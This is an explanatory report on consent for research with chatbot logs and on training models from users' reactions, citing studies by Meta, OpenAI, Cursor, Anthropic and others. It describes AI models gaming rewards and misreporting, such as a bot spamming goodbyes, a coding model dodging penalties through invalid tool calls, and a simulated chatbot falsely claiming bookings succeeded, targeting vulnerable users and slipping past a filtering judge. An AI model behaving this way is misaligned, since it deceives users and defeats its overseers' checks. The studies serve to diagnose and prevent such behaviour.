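| Design | What Denise would see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the moment of use | A message in the chat asking to count her opinion in a study | Interruptions, and more guarded remarks afterwards |
| Separate opt-in for research on values | A question of its own, apart from the terms and the training setting | Fewer participants, who may differ from other users |
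| Donated logs | An invitation to review her old chats and hand over those she chooses | Small samples with the embarrassing parts missing |
| Debriefing | An explanation after the study, with a way to delete her data | It comes too late for her to refuse |

A notice is only useful if people can understand it. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) recommends telling participants that they will be talking to a language model, what the risks are, and how researchers will collect, store and use the data. To show a notice when Denise typed an opinion, a company's software would have to recognise the opinion as she typed it, and it would sometimes mistake a joke for one and interrupt her. Some university hospitals instead give incoming patients a single notice that researchers may review their records. A similar notice at the start would annoy Denise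 less, but she might have forgotten it by the time she mentioned her rent.

The loss of accuracy from a separate opt-in is easier to estimate. Suppose 5% of users would opt in, but 90% would stay in a study that included them by default. On a question that divides users evenly, with the same correlation of 0.005 between people's answers and their presence in the data, Meng's formula gives an error of about 1.1 percentage points for the opt-in study and less than 0.1 for the other. The gap could be much larger, since people who volunteer to discuss their values may have unusual ones. At a correlation of 0.05, the opt-in study's error would be 11 points. The company could reduce the problem by inviting a random sample of users, paying them and sending reminders, but this would cost more than searching logs it already has.

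Donating logs gives people the most control, because they can read their chats before deciding whether to share them. Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT's memory relied on such donations. But Denise's chats also contain facts about her landlord and her mother, who haven't consented. Researchers would need to remove those details or leave out some conversations.

Debriefing works best as an addition to consent. Zhang and colleagues warned their participants that chatting with the bots might reveal private information, but didn't mention that the experiment encouraged them to disclose it. The researchers explained this afterwards and offered to delete the data. A company that did the same would have to keep the chats out of training until people had time to respond, since deleting a chat doesn't undo training on it.

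The more covert a company's method is, the more the company needs to change. An announced interview already meets most of the objections. Anthropic, for example, told its interviewees about the research and possible publication before they began. But a company that announces its interviews may still not tell people what else it infers about them, such as the player types in the gaming survey. It could show them those inferences in a debriefing and let them object.

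When a company discloses that it learns from conversations, the choice it should give users depends on what it wants to learn. A clear notice and an easy opt-out seem enough if it wants to learn how long its letters should be, because few users would be surprised or harmed. If it wants to record who favours rent caps, it should ask for separate permission, even if its terms already cover "research".

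If the company wants to use conversations for a new purpose that users didn't expect, it should ask for their consent to that use. Some former users will never reply. The company could either leave their chats out or remove the identifying details and ask an outside board whether it may use them. The board could apply the five conditions for waiving consent even where the law doesn't require it. The review would delay the study, and the board might refuse.

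Concealed elicitation is the hardest method to make acceptable, because fully notifying users would end the concealment. Researchers can instead recruit people who agree beforehand that they may be misled about the study's purpose, and tell them the truth afterwards. The Common Rule exempts studies that use this kind of deception, but only if they are brief and harmless and the researchers have no reason to think participants would find them offensive or embarrassing. A company could recruit a few hundred volunteers on those terms, though the sample would be less natural. It could not assume that everyone who uses its app had agreed to the same terms. If it had Denise's bot secretly poll all its users about the election, apologizing and offering a delete button the following month would not make up for denying them the choice.

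## Training models on users' reactions

If Denise lets the company train on her chats, the heart she gave the bot's joke can influence how the bot talks to everyone. It does so in four steps:

1. The company logs each reply with the conversation before it and any reaction. The joke gets a 1 because of Denise's heart, and the bot's other replies that evening get a 0.
2. The company trains a reward model on many such examples. The model estimates how likely any reply is to get a heart, including replies that no user has seen.
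3. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several replies to a stored prompt and the reward model scores them. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that it writes more replies like the highest-scoring one. This happens thousands of times.
4. The company runs a live A/B test to see whether the new version gets more hearts than the old one.

Nobody asks Denise why she liked the joke, so the reward model can only learn what replies with hearts tend to have in common, such as compliments or exclamation marks, and she may not care about either.

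### Meta's experiment with hearts

At Meta, Han and colleagues took all four steps with Meta AI, where users can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart. They chose hearts because there were enough of them to train on, their meaning seemed clear, and people who gave them tended to keep using the product. When the share of a new user's first-day replies that got hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

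These are correlations, although the analysis accounted for how much people used the bot on their first day. Someone who already enjoys chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back. A ten-point difference is also very large, since only about 0.1% of replies got a heart.

To give the reward model enough hearts to learn from, the researchers assembled one million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. The finished model ranked a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Its average scores for each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But the model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down refusals even when the chatbot was right to refuse.

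The other 900,000 examples got a 0 because nobody had given them a heart, which doesn't mean that nobody liked them. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a reaction as the joint result of two things, whether the user likes the reply and whether the user bothers to react:

P(heart) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user reacts, if they like it)

Suppose users liked 60% of replies and gave a heart to one in 600 of those. Then 0.1% of replies would get hearts, and users would have liked about 60% of the replies without hearts, which are labeled 0. A model trained on these labels learns partly what people like and partly when they feel like tapping a heart. On Meta AI, users often tapped one when saying goodbye.

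Han and colleagues then trained a larger chatbot with three reward models. The helpfulness and safety models had learned from expert annotators, and the third model predicted hearts. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four replies, and training favoured the best. A penalty limited changes to the chatbot's original behaviour. The researchers made three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

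| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The aggressive version received about 280 more hearts per million prompts, but more than 998,000 replies still got none. We don't know whether the people who didn't react liked the new version more, less or the same.

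The moderate version's gain is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, so the true increase could be under 1% or nearly 19%. That range may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent dozens. The aggressive version's gain is much clearer, at 187 to 374 extra hearts per million.

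In exchange, helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. Only differences between them matter, through what is called the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(annotators prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

By this formula, the fall from 1.53 to 1.28 means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, if the gap were the same on every prompt. That's a modest loss per reply, but it would affect everyone who used the chatbot, including people who never give hearts.

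### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The increase in "bye" is an example of reward hacking, which means raising a reward model's score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned this association, and reinforcement learning then trained the chatbot to say "bye" more often. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and said it again each time the user typed more. In another example, a high-scoring reply answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

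Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who gave them came back, but training on hearts produced a chatbot that tended to end the conversation. A correlation found in old logs may not hold once a company trains on it. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the aggressive version raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points. At 8% better odds of staying per ten points, that would improve the odds by about 0.02%.

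The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users had given many of the original hearts. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. A user like Denise might enjoy that from a companion bot, but someone asking about tenancy law may not want it.

Han and colleagues also say that this kind of reward is unusually hard for researchers to interpret because users define it. Annotators' guidelines show what they were told to look for, but there is no such document for hearts. The researchers used a program to measure how positive a text sounds and read examples, but they acknowledge that this doesn't scale and can miss subtler changes. If the people who built the reward can't say exactly what it encourages, users and regulators have little chance of finding out.

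The users had not agreed to this study in particular. The company's internal review board judged the risk minimal, and the researchers analysed the chats under the product's terms of service, without identifying details.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that gave users' ratings more influence. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with many reward signals, which cover such things as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

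The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with every new model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the good figures rather than a few testers' impressions.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

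*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that several candidates went into the live test and that the winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. When someone later asked HH, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea had potential.

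OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The two accounts also differ on how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse. According to the reporters, OpenAI's teams concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

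On either account, approval data outweighed the judgement of people whose job was to notice such problems. Praise for a business idea is pleasant to read, and users in the live test rated what they liked accurately, but ratings made in the moment couldn't show what happens to someone who acts on the praise. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough. HH also did well on daily return, which takes longer to measure than a thumbs-up, so people may keep coming back to a chatbot that flatters them.

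OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when live tests look good, and to explain subtle updates to users. It admitted that its release notes had said too little about the sycophantic update. Users noticed the problem anyway because the flattery was blatant. If the update had only made ChatGPT slightly more likely to agree with people's politics, there might have been no complaints to prompt a rollback.

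The rollback didn't restore a neutral model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and the company had gone back to one of them. The pressure to please users also continued. In October 2025, after a safer model had replaced GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new model wasn't connecting with users, in a message that linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

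### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy can also come from feedback other than thumbs and heart reactions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. Even a slight preference of this kind can have a large effect after training.

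Suppose that 55% of the time, people choose a reply that agrees with the user over one that is otherwise equally good. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model scores the agreeing reply 0.2 higher. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2k), where k is larger when the penalty is weaker.

- Before training, the chatbot agrees half the time, so the odds are 1 to 1.
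- When k = 5, the odds are multiplied by e¹ ≈ 2.7, and the chatbot agrees 73% of the time.
- When k = 10, they are multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4, and it agrees 88% of the time.

In this example, a 55% preference for agreement produces a chatbot that agrees 88% of the time, although no user asked for one that nearly always agrees. The figures are invented, and real replies differ in many other ways that affect their scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that, in general, a small amount of training increases agreement if replies that agree with the user have a higher average reward than replies that don't. As a remedy, the paper proposes considering only models that agree with users no more than before training, and looking among them for the one closest to what ordinary training would produce.

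This remedy requires someone to decide in advance that extra agreement is a fault. Denise might want the bot to agree with her more often, and sometimes she'll be right. No one can tell from the ratings whether users rewarded a reply because it was correct or because they hoped to hear it.

### Learning from corrections

Supporters of training on conversations can reply that hearts and thumbs are crude signals. A correction like Denise's "shorter" is more specific. It also takes her some effort, and a chatbot can't easily get one by flattering her.

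*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces two ways to use such messages. It uses the WildChat dataset. A language model classified 26.5% of the user messages in that dataset as new attempts that contained feedback and only 1.25% as praise.

In their first method, the chatbot uses a user's complaint to rewrite the reply that disappointed them. Training then makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original. The method also uses a "persona", a short summary of what the user seems to like, which a model writes from earlier chats. Denise's might include her preference for brief letters in plain English.

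The second method is for requests that drew no feedback. The chatbot writes 64 replies to each, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the chatbot is trained to favour the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one.

In the main test, a language model simulated how each user would rate the new replies against ChatGPT's original ones in WildChat. The table shows how often the model preferred the new reply when the chatbot had no access to a persona.

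| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Best of 64 replies, judged by a general reward model | 47.9% |
| Best of 64 replies, judged with the user's persona | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting alone, which added about 14 points. The users' feedback added almost 6 more, which is still a useful gain. A small human study supports the overall result. Ten people compared 50 replies each and preferred the two methods' replies to the untrained model's in 73% and 74% of cases.

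The chats also needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues used an existing reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original, and removed other low-quality examples. Without this filtering, the improvement from user-guided rewrites fell to 2.5 points. Filtering makes sense because some feedback was harmful or contradicted the user's earlier request, but it also meant that which user corrections were used for training depended on the reward model's standards.

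Training on chats from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten people. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with a reward model built from 186,000 pieces of feedback in WildChat. The model matched or beat conventional reward models and improved as more users contributed.

The personas give a very different picture of users from Meta's hearts. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer a serious, formal tone and only 4.9% a casual and humorous one. WildChat's users came to a general chatbot, often for writing or programming, and a language model inferred their tastes from what they wrote. Meta's users gave hearts most readily in emotional conversations. A company could sincerely conclude that users want a bubblier chatbot or a more formal one, depending on which signal it used. Half of the WildChat sample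 seemed to prefer long, informative answers and 36% concise ones, which counts against the claim that users prefer shorter answers.

### Learning from dissatisfaction

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that people complain more than they praise. In its collection of 88,920 chats, also drawn from WildChat, about 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. DRIFT uses the replies that users disliked as examples of what to avoid, whereas other methods often use the replies that users liked as examples to imitate.

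Training starts with 491 conversations in which a user was dissatisfied with one reply and satisfied with the next. In each later round, the current chatbot is shown a reply that a real user disliked, along with the user's complaint, and writes a new reply. Training then favours the new reply over the old one. The new replies improve as the chatbot does, while the disliked ones stay the same, so the two remain clearly different. In some other methods, the two replies become so similar that the chatbot can learn little from comparing them.

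The method assumes that the new reply is usually better. Nobody checks this, but the assumption seems reasonable when the user has explained the problem.

DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a test of complex requests, from 48.7 to 51.7. Liu and colleagues had found complaints to be of little use on the same test. A rival method that imitated the replies users liked lowered the model's score to 37.9 after two rounds. When the researchers continued DRIFT for five rounds, the score reached 52.5 in the fourth and fell to 51.2 in the fifth. They also found that learning from complaints did not make the model easier to misuse or more toxic.

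On a second test, AlpacaEval, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's 46.6% of the time, up from 37.7%. But after correction for the judge's tendency to favour long answers, the rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from longer answers, which Denise had complained about.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from real users. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with data in which GPT-4, not a user, had scored the replies. A 14-billion-parameter model's WildBench score rose from 55.1 to 59.3 with this data, and to 58.4 with real complaints. This suggests that the way DRIFT pairs old and new replies matters at least as much as whether the feedback comes from users.

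A third method needs neither ratings nor pairs of replies. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the chatbot reconsider its old reply after reading what the user wrote next. For each word, or part of a word, they calculate:

A = log [ P(word | conversation and the user's next message) / P(word | conversation) ]

Suppose the bot's letter to Denise's landlord included a long courtesy beginning with "Furthermore", a word that had a 20% chance when the bot wrote the letter. With Denise's reaction, "shorter", added to the context, the chance falls to 5%. A is then log(0.05 / 0.20), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely in similar letters. Words whose chance rises get a positive A, and training makes them more likely.

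After training on 14,000 conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model improved slightly on every test. Its score on one that checks whether a model follows instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A smaller model gained more on AlpacaEval but got worse at difficult mathematical and programming requests. Researchers overseeing this kind of training can see which words a particular complaint discouraged, but they have no reward model to test and no list of preferences to read, so it would be hard to say what the chatbot had learned from all the conversations together.

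### What companies do with reactions in 2026

Meta still uses reactions, but it has become warier of training on them directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. The data remained noisy even after extensive filtering, so paid annotators' preferences became the main reward. Only the predictions of continuing and of thumbs-up helped to select training examples.

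The annotators' independent judgement didn't necessarily keep approval in check, since they ranked replies by how engaging they were and the project's stated goal was to increase engagement. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, the best of them by 19.4% on the company's measure of depth. The models also became much better at following instructions, with the success rate rising from 59.2% to 84.8%.

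Companies can also use people's reactions to shape a chatbot without training it on them. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta chooses which versions of an assistant to test live. One model estimates from the text of a reply whether the user will start another session within six hours. A further calculation turns the model's scores on 4,832 fixed examples into a forecast of engagement over a week. In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the forecast never predicted the wrong direction, whereas the raw scores did so 31 times. Li and colleagues use the forecast to choose between saved stages of training and between sets of instructions. However, picking the highest-scoring of many versions may favour quirks that happen to raise the score, much as training on the score would.

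The fastest training cycle is in programming. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the coding tool company Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In a live test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Cursor found reward hacking too. The company had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that the model was editing less often and changed the reward.

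Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to sustain, because people trying to get work done will object when a model fails them. This is a good argument for code, because users can see whether it runs. It is weaker for a companion bot or an adviser, since someone who gets a flattering answer may have no reason to object until much later, if ever.

Anthropic uses chats differently, to find out where its chatbot, Claude, is too eager to please. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against Claude's answer (18%) as when they didn't (9%).

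The researchers used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships. Claude gave two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, rather than by whether a user would have liked them. To test the new models, the researchers had them continue conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, taken from those that users had shared by pressing a feedback button. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, and it was less sycophantic on other subjects too. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of this came from the new training, because many other things changed between the two models.

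This approach makes the standard easier to inspect than one inferred from a million heart reactions, because anyone can read the constitution. But the standard is Anthropic's view of what is good for users. If Denise thinks a bot should take her side against her landlord, her chats may help Anthropic identify that wish as a problem, but she has no say in whether it counts as one.

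## How a chatbot changes the preferences it learns from

Asking people what they want can change what they say. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a classic experiment in which people preferred a medical treatment more often when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. A chatbot has more opportunities than a questionnaire to influence people, because it replies to them, can return to a subject repeatedly, and may have learned in training which replies people like. If a chatbot keeps telling a user that rent caps are sensible and she comes to agree, software that learns from their conversations will record the opinion as hers.

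### Separating influence from opinion

We can write what a company observes as a sum:

observed preference = prior preference + effect(b)

Here b stands for how the bot behaves, such as whether it argues for one side. The effect can be positive, negative or zero.

Suppose 40 of 100 users favour a rent cap before they discuss it with the bot. The conversations persuade 15 more to support it and nobody to oppose it, so the company counts 55 in favour in its log. It could then announce that most of its users want a cap, although its own chatbot created that majority.

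Nobody can work out the bot's effect from the 55 alone. The bot could have added 15 to an original 40, left an original 55 unchanged, or put people off and reduced an original 60 by 5. Some users may write that the bot has changed their minds, but many will state an opinion for the first time only after the bot has given its own.

One solution is to ask a random group of users for their opinion before the bot discusses the subject. If 40% of them favour a cap and 55% of the other users do after their conversations, the bot's effect is about 15 points. It's better to ask only some users, because the question might affect the conversations that follow. The groups need to be fairly large. Chance alone could easily move the difference by 14 points either way with 100 people in each group, and by about 4 points with 1,000 in each.

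The company could also randomly give half the users a bot that argues for caps and the other half one that explains both sides. If 55% of the first group and 43% of the second end up in favour, the difference in the bots' behaviour accounts for about 12 percentage points. This doesn't reveal what users preferred beforehand, since the balanced bot may have influenced them too. To measure that, the company would need a third group whose bot avoided the subject until the company asked for their views.

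Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about people who misjudge their own experiences. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and an observer sees only the choices. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, it seems to the user to succeed with probability

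ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, and the user recognises every success but mistakes a quarter of the failures for successes. To this user, the option seems to succeed 55% of the time (0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6). The user's choices will follow the same pattern as those of someone who perceives outcomes accurately and whose option really does succeed 55% of the time, so an observer can't tell the two users apart from their choices, however long it watches.

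An observer who can intervene may do better. Biechy and colleagues show that a long enough run of deliberate failures can expose confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, because a biased user keeps choosing the failing option after an unbiased user would have given up on it. The test doesn't work for every kind of bias, and a company would need a very good reason to give its users bad results on purpose when asking them first would be kinder.

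### A month with a warmer chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used both of these methods with real people. They adjusted a language model's internal numbers to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions. Participants talked to the bot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Before and after the four weeks, they said how much they wanted AI companionship in future.

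After adjusting for their earlier answers, people who had used the warm versions scored 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale of desire for future companionship than those who had used the cold ones. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation each, and the bot's warmth made no detectable difference a month later. The change therefore seems to require repeated use, which companion apps encourage.

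People came to want the warm bot more, but not because they enjoyed it more. In the first session they rated it 11 points more engaging than the cold bot, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Across all versions, 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the bot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who got a warm bot instead of a cold one, one more developed this pattern. Warmth had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

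The 5.8-point increase is modest but good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change a preference that outlasts the conversation. If a company gave everyone the warm version, it would see growing demand for companionship and might respond by making the next model warmer. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already not far below that level.

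### Training on simulated approval

Training could also lead a chatbot to influence people without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulation, months before OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, then collected new conversations.

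| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking: a tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about a failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
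| Politics: a question reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot reliably learned this behaviour within a few rounds of training. Results were similar for Google's Gemma-2 models, including one over three times as large.

The booking results most resemble the problem of the 55 users. After the tool failed, the chatbot might ask whether the user was sure about going to New York in such weather. If the user dropped the plan, the log would record that they changed their mind and perhaps gave a good rating. An analyst who couldn't see the failed booking would have no reason to doubt the change of mind or the rating.

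Most people don't reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans while treating everyone else properly, which meant it could win approval from both groups.

This makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. At that rate, the trained chatbot also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

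The researchers tried two main remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It also improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have wrongly concluded the problem was solved. They also had another model remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it backfired. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of making them, which the judge was less likely to detect.

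These experiments show what a chatbot can learn when approval rewards manipulation, but not how many real people would reward it, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. Their descriptions of the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the bot, though the chatbot also learned to target them without that clue. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, and say that repeating the training with real users would be costly and possibly unethical. Simulated users also have no lasting preferences to change, so the results are more about winning approval than changing what people value.

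### Approval from real users

Anthropic's data provide some evidence that real users approve of conversations like these. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the Clio system to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe form, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

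In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the simulations, but it's weaker evidence than an experiment. People who rate replies may differ from those who don't, and someone who wants to hand over a difficult decision may be content with the result. The software also analyzed each conversation separately, so the researchers had no record of what these users had valued before.

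Some users expressed regret after sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when they first received the draft would have recorded approval.

### Advertisements inside the replies

A company might want to influence users because someone has paid it to. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that included product recommendations in its answers. Software inferred each user's interests and personality from the chat, chose a relevant product and prompted the model to mention it. If a user asked for a diet and exercise plan, the chatbot might recommend a particular calorie-counting app.

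The researchers randomly assigned 179 Americans to one of six groups. Each group used a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements with a "Sponsored" link, running on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and writing a cover letter. They thought the study was about the chatbot's personality, and learned the real purpose at the end.

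In the groups with advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that they were looking at advertising. Some took the links for references and thought they made the answers more credible. In the groups where the advertising was labelled, about half said they hadn't noticed the label. Hardly anyone clicked on it, and more people asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

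Of the six versions, GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements got the highest ratings for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance. Its ratings were lower when the advertisements were labelled. Another language model, judging answers to a standard set of questions, had scored the advertising version worse in every category. When the researchers later asked participants about advertising in chatbots, many called it manipulative or intrusive. A company that looked only at the ratings could therefore conclude that users preferred a product many of them objected to once they understood it.

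Each group had only about 30 people, so the differences in ratings are suggestive at best. The chatbot also advertised at every remotely relevant opportunity, which a real company might avoid. Because the study didn't measure what people would have chosen without the advertisements, it can't show how far their preferences moved.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, and secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people who chose without any influence should have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The last column shows the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across people, with those who noticed no promotion counted as zero.

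| How people looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

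In terms of the formula, the prior preference was about 20%, and the persuading chatbot added about 41 points. From its log alone, we would infer that three in five readers wanted those books. The warning and labels lowered the figure by less than 6 points, which could be chance. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but the share was still double what we would expect without influence.

Most of these preferences were weak. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, only 30% to 39% of each group kept it, with no clear difference between groups. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. They may have come to like it, or it may have been as good as any other. Persuading someone to choose an ebook worth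 less than a dollar to them is presumably much easier than changing their view of rent caps.

A chatbot might be able to influence users without recommending anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explores how a shopping assistant could favour a sponsor through its choice of questions. The paper uses only synthetic data, so it isn't evidence about real shoppers, but the idea is plausible. If an assistant asked Denise how much storage she needed but never asked about her budget, it would learn a true preference and could still lead her to an expensive wardrobe.

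### Which preferences should count?

Even if the company knew that its bot had won over 15 users, it would have to decide whether to train the next model for the opinions they held before or the ones they hold now. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why this is difficult. Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed set of preferences. They replace this with a score that also depends on the person's state of mind, θ:

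R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation, a is what the AI does, and s′ is the situation that results. The person's state of mind includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's action can change it. The person could then score the same event differently, giving it a good score before the change and a bad one after.

In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so he gives the first one an AI shows him a score of −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later one +100. After two the total is zero, and from the third onwards it is positive. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment therefore gets the highest total by converting him. He would have objected to this beforehand, but he is delighted about it afterwards.

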